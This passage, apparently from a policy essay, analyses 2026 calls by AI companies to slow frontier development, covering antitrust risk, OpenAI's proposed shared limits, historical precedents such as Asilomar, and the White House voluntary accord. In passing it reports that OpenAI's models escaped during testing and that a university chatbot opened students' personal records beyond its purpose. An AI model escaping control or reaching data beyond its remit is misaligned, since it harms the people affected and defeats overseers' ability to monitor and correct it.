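On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The claim looks rather weak on the public statements alone. Competitors who say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything. Altman firmly promised to admit independent evaluators, but he did not promise Amodei that OpenAI would train less. The two companies also paused for different reasons and for different lengths of time. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to each other, because it is expensive and their lawyers will want them to avoid creating more evidence.

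Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused without a waiver, but neither had promised the other to do so again. A binding promise to train more slowly is much closer to what competition law forbids than talking about how to build a secure test environment.

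In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts it had consulted. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which kinds of cooperation regulators considered acceptable, without giving a few very rich competitors a general licence to cooperate. However, it does not normally bind private plaintiffs, so it might have helped the companies defend themselves against the September lawsuit but would not have prevented the subscribers from bringing it.

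The government could avoid much of the difficulty by imposing the limits itself, since companies that obey a law do not need to agree among themselves. Trump's opposition made such a law unlikely in the near future.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

At the end of the year, OpenAI returned to the idea of coordination. In a policy document, it promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and to argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a system in which developers would have to show at each limit that they had adequate safeguards before going further.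 The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

This would turn each company's private conditional commitment into a shared one. A company that held back at a limit would have less reason to fear losing ground, because its competitors would have to meet the same requirement. But OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

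It suggested that developers use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI decided to publish how its scores had changed over time, to help establish a common measure.

Perplexity is a number that outsiders could check, unlike the 2023 letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4". Laboratories would have to use the same test passages and count words in the same way for their scores to be comparable. The more serious weakness is that a model can become better at using tools or hacking without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. Both of OpenAI's pauses involved reinforcement learning, which teaches models to complete tasks. A limit based mainly on perplexity might therefore miss the kind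 of progress that led the company to stop, leaving the other tests to detect it.

### Sincere fears or a business strategy

The companies calling for a slowdown were also competing for customers and reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He objects that Amodei's company was winning the race. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf concludes that people should not entrust Amodei with so much power over the industry's pace.

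Gizmodo is suspicious of the companies' wording. Anthropic had called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. No such mechanism exists, so a company can endorse one and carry on as before. Seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had also withdrawn its own promise to pause. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most concerned about safety while trying not to fall far enough behind to lose customers.

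A shortage of computing power gave OpenAI a further motive to pause training that summer and autumn. Demand for Astra was straining its computers, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. OpenAI had less to lose from a pause because it could use some of the idle computers to serve customers. The shortage cannot explain the August pause, however, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra, and the monitoring it introduced that month uses more computing power.

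Good evidence also suggests that many of the fears were sincere. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its environments in April, months before it told the public, so it was not seeking immediate publicity. The 267 people who signed the staff letter anonymously could not have been trying to improve their reputations. The president publicly attacked Amodei over his proposal, and the proposal helped prompt a lawsuit, neither of which clearly helped a company about to sell shares.

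These facts are better evidence about the employees than about the companies as a whole. Pachocki may be sincerely worried while OpenAI's investors want it to keep up with Anthropic, and the company's decisions will reflect both. The two explanations can also both be true, since the leader of a race who fears an accident has both a selfish and an unselfish reason to want everyone to slow down.

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, but this does not settle the matter, because none of the three had named a rate of progress that would require a sacrifice from his own company. Independent evaluators with full access would provide a better test, especially if they could publish their findings without the company's permission. Their reports would be as useful to a rival or regulator who thought the companies were acting out of self-interest as to one who believed them.

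## What the history is used to show about self-governance

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, and commentators were looking to earlier episodes for guidance. Some took the biologists' moratorium as proof that AI researchers could stop, but others concluded from the AI field's own record that they never would.

### "The biologists paused, so AI researchers can"

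In a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) on 5 October, Michael Hadjiargyrou urged AI companies and scientists to hold a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference and model their safety rules on its principles. Two American radio programmes discussed the comparison later that month. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, called a slowdown a collective action problem, in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". Here & Now broadcast *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) the next day. The idea was already popular in 2023, when Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* presented the biotechnology industry as a model AI could aspire to.

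AI researchers already met at Asilomar in 2017 and adopted a set of principles, but these did not stop any research. Whether another meeting would achieve more depends on how similar AI research is to recombinant DNA research.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | The most capable AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop | A small field, mostly in public institutions | A handful of companies within a very large field |
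| Money at stake | Mainly research grants | Hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and equipment |
| Control by funders | The NIH could attach rules to its grants | Investors want growth, and no single funder covers the field |
| Defining the dangerous work | Two types of experiment that a researcher could recognise in advance | Abilities that developers may discover only after training |
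| Checking compliance | Nobody checked | Outsiders can find large data centres but cannot see what runs in them |

In a comment on an online forum, Kumar lists several reasons why AI would be harder to pause, including its incentives and the size and global spread of its research community. The incentives are a much bigger obstacle than the size and spread of the community. A pause on the largest training runs needs only the few companies that can afford them. But Karpf notes that one of these companies, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares while talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The biologists, by contrast, gave up some months of work on a technique that had not yet earned anyone much money.

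Hazardous research is also harder to define in AI than it was in biology. Quartz concluded that the AI industry needed to agree on which kinds of research were hazardous, as the biologists had. Biologists knew when planning an experiment whether it involved a tumour virus, but a company planning a training run cannot be sure which abilities the model will have at the end. Still, some categories are fairly clear. Anthropic singled out "higher-risk" training environments in the summer of 2026, and a rule against training models with live internet access would be about as easy to understand as the biologists' list.

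Compliance with a pause is arguably easier to verify in AI than it was in biology. Recombinant DNA work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* points out, so anyone could have cheated. Kumar notes that the pause did not stop DNA research in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The usual claim that everyone complied is therefore true only of open science. Western biologists stopped without any assurance about Soviet laboratories because they did not think they were in a race with them. Their example is therefore little evidence of what rivals will do when each fears that the other will get ahead.

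The precedent supports a short pause well when the work is clearly defined and the pause has an expected end. OpenAI and Anthropic each managed something like this in 2026 without waiting for the other. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no single laboratory could risk pausing alone. A leading company can evidently risk a pause of a few weeks. Kumar thinks an effective AI pause would have to last much longer than the biologists' and probably have no fixed end. The events of 1974–75 are a weak precedent for that kind of pause.

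### "Fifty years of warnings and delay prove that the field cannot govern itself"

The most detailed source for this argument is Powell's history of the 1972 Serbelloni meeting, where researchers listed dangers and then recommended no limits on their work. Karpf (2026) makes the argument more bluntly in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, based on today's companies. He writes that they lack both the will and the "enforcement capacity" to limit the harm they do, and that their leaders will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient.

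Researchers' stated reasons for not stopping changed over time. In 1973 and 2009, they mostly said that dangerous machines were far away. In 2023 and 2026, the companies mostly said that their competitors would continue.

The early forecast was rather good. Most people in Michie's 1972 survey expected human-level machines to take fifty years or more, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fifty years and five months after the Serbelloni meeting. A moratorium in 1972 would have delayed decades of useful research on programs that had little in common with the systems people now worry about.

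Researchers failed to arrange any way of noticing when the reason for waiting no longer held. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 was still reassured by slow progress a few years before deep learning transformed the field. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Pachocki, one of the people best placed to judge, thus thought the time for waiting was nearly over, although "much longer" again gives no date.

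Karpf's criticism is stronger against the second reason, competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before keeping it would have meant giving up very much. But his charges about will and capacity need separate answers, and there is evidence of some will. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. In September Altman told a television interviewer that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". No law required either company to do this. Karpf appears to be right about capacity, because no AI company or association has yet managed to make another company stop.

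Even if the history is treated as a series of tests that the field failed, it is too short to show that the field would rarely succeed. Suppose there were six tests (the Serbelloni meeting, Weizenbaum's book, Joy's essay, the AAAI panel, the Asilomar principles and the 2023 letter), each with the same independent chance *p* of leading to a general halt. The chance of six failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is about 5 per cent if *p* is 0.39. By the usual statistical standard, six failures are therefore just about compatible with a field that succeeds almost two times in five.

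Even a count of six episodes is generous, because the Serbelloni group and the AAAI panel never proposed a halt, and only the 2023 letter asked the whole field for a moratorium. The episodes were also not independent, since some of the same people took part in several of them. And if researchers become more willing to stop as the danger gets closer, their inaction in 1972 is poor evidence of what they would do in 2026. A better argument against self-governance than counting episodes is that companies that cannot bind one another have a reason to keep going, and that reason gets stronger as the potential rewards grow.

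This does not establish that a government would do better, as Karpf acknowledges. He would have favoured strong federal regulation under a different president, but he expects no sensible AI policy from the Trump administration. He prefers local campaigns against data centres, which would slow the industry while people rebuild the government's ability to regulate it.

### "Action always comes too early or too late"

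In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that people now often cite when discussing new inventions. When a technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The polygraph, or lie detector, illustrates this. Issues in Science and Technology traces its spread from 1921, when John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried his version on a theft case. American courts soon refused to accept its results, but employers took it up. In 1983 a congressional research office found little scientific evidence for its validity, and estimated that organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring. Congress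 was still able to ban most private employers from using it in 1988, 67 years after Larson's test.

AI researchers have faced each side of the dilemma in turn. In 1973 a few funding bodies could have stopped most of the work, but nobody could have told them which programs would matter. The hazards are now much easier to describe, but stopping would be expensive for people far outside the industry. Spending on data centres has sped up the American economy and raised the value of many people's savings, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

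One response is to get the information sooner. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. She found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had fixed the fault when they saw it in the access logs, but they kept no official record because no rule required one. The European Union's AI law would not have required a report either, since it covers serious incidents in high-risk systems, and the fault did not count as serious or the chatbot as high-risk.

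August wants the law to require registration of the most capable models before deployment, incident reports within a fixed time, and independent audits that include systems still being tested. Audits during testing matter because OpenAI's models escaped at that stage, and she writes that staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders heard anything. As she says, none of these measures would slow anyone down. People would learn earlier that they ought to act, but the measures wouldn't make it any easier to do so.

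A conditional commitment is meant to address both halves of the dilemma. A company makes a promise early, when it has little to lose by doing so, and acts on it later, when it has evidence of danger. Anthropic built its first policy this way, but both problems came back. The tests for biological weapons were inconclusive, and competition had made the promise harder to keep. If a company can revise its promise, it puts off the real decision until the promise is hardest to keep.

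Amodei made another such promise in November 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise may well be sincere, but it depends on the company changing its own opinion, and no outsider could tell when that had happened.

Conditional commitments work better when someone other than the promiser can enforce them. The biologists' rules lasted after 1976 partly because the NIH could withhold funding. A law could make AI commitments enforceable, and so could a contract between rivals if competition law allowed it.

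Another possibility is a delay that applies without regulators having to prove that any particular model is dangerous. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei has suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. A company could then develop at most six generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. But the rule would limit how often models improve, not how much, so a very large jump could still take everyone by surprise.

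Collingridge did not expect people to get much better at predicting the effects of technology. He advised them to prefer choices they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. OpenAI made such a choice when it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model as it had released GPT-2. This kind of caution is much less burdensome than a pause, but it cannot help if a mistake kills everyone.

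### "No technology is ever given up"

Robert Fano said in 1964 that nobody could ever stop such things. Milder versions of this claim are still common. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and August writes that no company or country can risk stopping first. As a general claim about technology, Fano's is false. Katja Grace, who also wrote the case study of Asilomar, gathered counterexamples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, examined technological restraint the same year in *Paths Untaken*. Such lists include the cases below, though their bases differ greatly.

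| Technology | How far people held back | What the restraint rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven-month pause on some experiments | The scientists' own request, followed by conditions on grants |
| Cloning people and editing heritable genes | Very few known attempts | Scientific norms, backed by law in many countries |
| Vaccines against group A streptococcus | No human trials in the United States from the 1970s to the 2000s | Federal regulation |
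| Nuclear power | Much slower growth than planners once expected | Regulation, public opposition and cost |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Few outdoor experiments | Researchers' caution and public objections |
| Nuclear weapons | Many countries that could build them have not | Government decisions, alliances and treaties |
| Biological weapons | The United States ended its programme in 1969 | A government decision, then a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke |

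Only the recombinant DNA pause and the scarcity of experiments on reflecting sunlight depended mainly on researchers themselves. The pause was short, and reflecting sunlight has offered little profit. When people held back from something valuable for decades, governments were usually involved.

Human gene editing shows how norms and law can work together. Most scientists accepted that it was too early to edit embryos and implant them. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so and that twins had been born. Other scientists condemned him but could not punish him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

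A more recent case is closer to pure relinquishment by researchers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life and which might therefore evade immune systems. Some of the signers had been working towards such organisms. They acted before anyone could build one, showing foresight that the Serbelloni group did not. But they gave up much less than an AI company would, because no industry depended on mirror bacteria.

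Restraint can also unintentionally reveal information to rivals. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit, so he proposed that journals record the date of each paper and hold it back until it was safe to publish. Some journals agreed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists then noticed the lack of fission papers, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to take the idea seriously. An AI company that pauses because its model has a dangerous new ability likewise tells its rivals that the ability is within reach, and it tells them more if it explains the pause in detail, as the public might want.

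Lists of this kind probably understate how common restraint is, because people easily overlook technologies that nobody built. They may also include abandoned technologies that were simply not worth having. Grace acknowledged that this might be true of some of the weapons.

Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, a Newsday column of 6 December, places the AI leaders' recent appeals in a longer tradition of warnings. His examples include Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons and *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. He finds it unusual for the people creating a threat to ask others to stop them. This is less unusual than he suggests, since Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter asking biologists to put off experiments with the technique the two had developed. These examples also suggest a role for governments,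 because treaties limited nuclear arsenals and a federal agency banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in the United States ten years after Carson's book.

A long voluntary pause in AI would require rival companies to agree among themselves to hold back for years from a technology that each expects to be enormously profitable. None of these cases involves companies doing that.

### "Self-governance is a way to avoid regulation"

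On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with independent auditors and have a board committee at each company review the auditors' reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". NPR reports that some companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, and that Trump had promised earlier that day not to support restrictions on AI.

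Critics had reason to distrust self-governance. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. The biologists at Asilomar also had mixed motives. Quartz, citing Paul Berg's account, reports that one scientist there warned his colleagues that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation.

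Calling for restraint can even help fund the research. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about American scientists in the Cold War. Wilson describes a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which experts gained money and influence by advising the government and promoting arms control while weapons research continued. AI companies that kept their strongest models for internal use would be in a similar position, and their safety work could make continued development look more acceptable.

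It is harder to show that the White House accord prevented a law. Two weeks before the accord, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The accord may have made inaction more comfortable, but it did not cause it. By early December Congress still had not passed a law, and the companies were calling for legislation more insistently. On 30 November Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block training runs and releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. In 1977, by contrast, the biologists offered guidelines and opposed legislation.

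David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones could not. The companies therefore face accusations of self-interest whether they propose voluntary rules or compulsory ones. One way to judge these accusations is to ask what a company would give up under its own proposal. Karpf complained in September that Amodei wanted the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carried out. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days between models would restrict Anthropic as well, so proposing it is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay was. However, Amodei could propose it fairly safely if he did not expect Congress to agree.

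Defenders of self-governance reply that voluntary rules can prepare the way for law. The accord's signers accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. Something similar has happened in California, where a 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind that many of them had promised in Seoul. Legislators could require the frameworks more easily because companies had already written some. But the law lets the companies choose their own thresholds, so it requires them to publish frameworks without requiring them to stop at any particular point.

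The biologists' guidelines led to stricter local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, based its 1977 ordinance on the federal guidelines but added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Issues in Science and Technology names six other American communities where residents debated local rules, from Ann Arbor to San Diego. The regulations did not drive the research away, and Cambridge became one of the main centres of the biotechnology industry. The residents had a great advantage over today's critics of AI because the city had threatened to ban the research completely if their board could not agree on rules that the council would accept. That threat gave Harvard and MIT a strong reason to cooperate, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord faced nothing comparable.

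Karpf makes the same point about the independent evaluators whom Anthropic has let into its offices. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires bank supervisors, and that without such backing the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent if they earned a fifth of what the people at the next desk did, since they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation. A law requiring them would answer Karpf's objection about legal authority, but someone would still have to pay them enough to turn down jobs at Anthropic.
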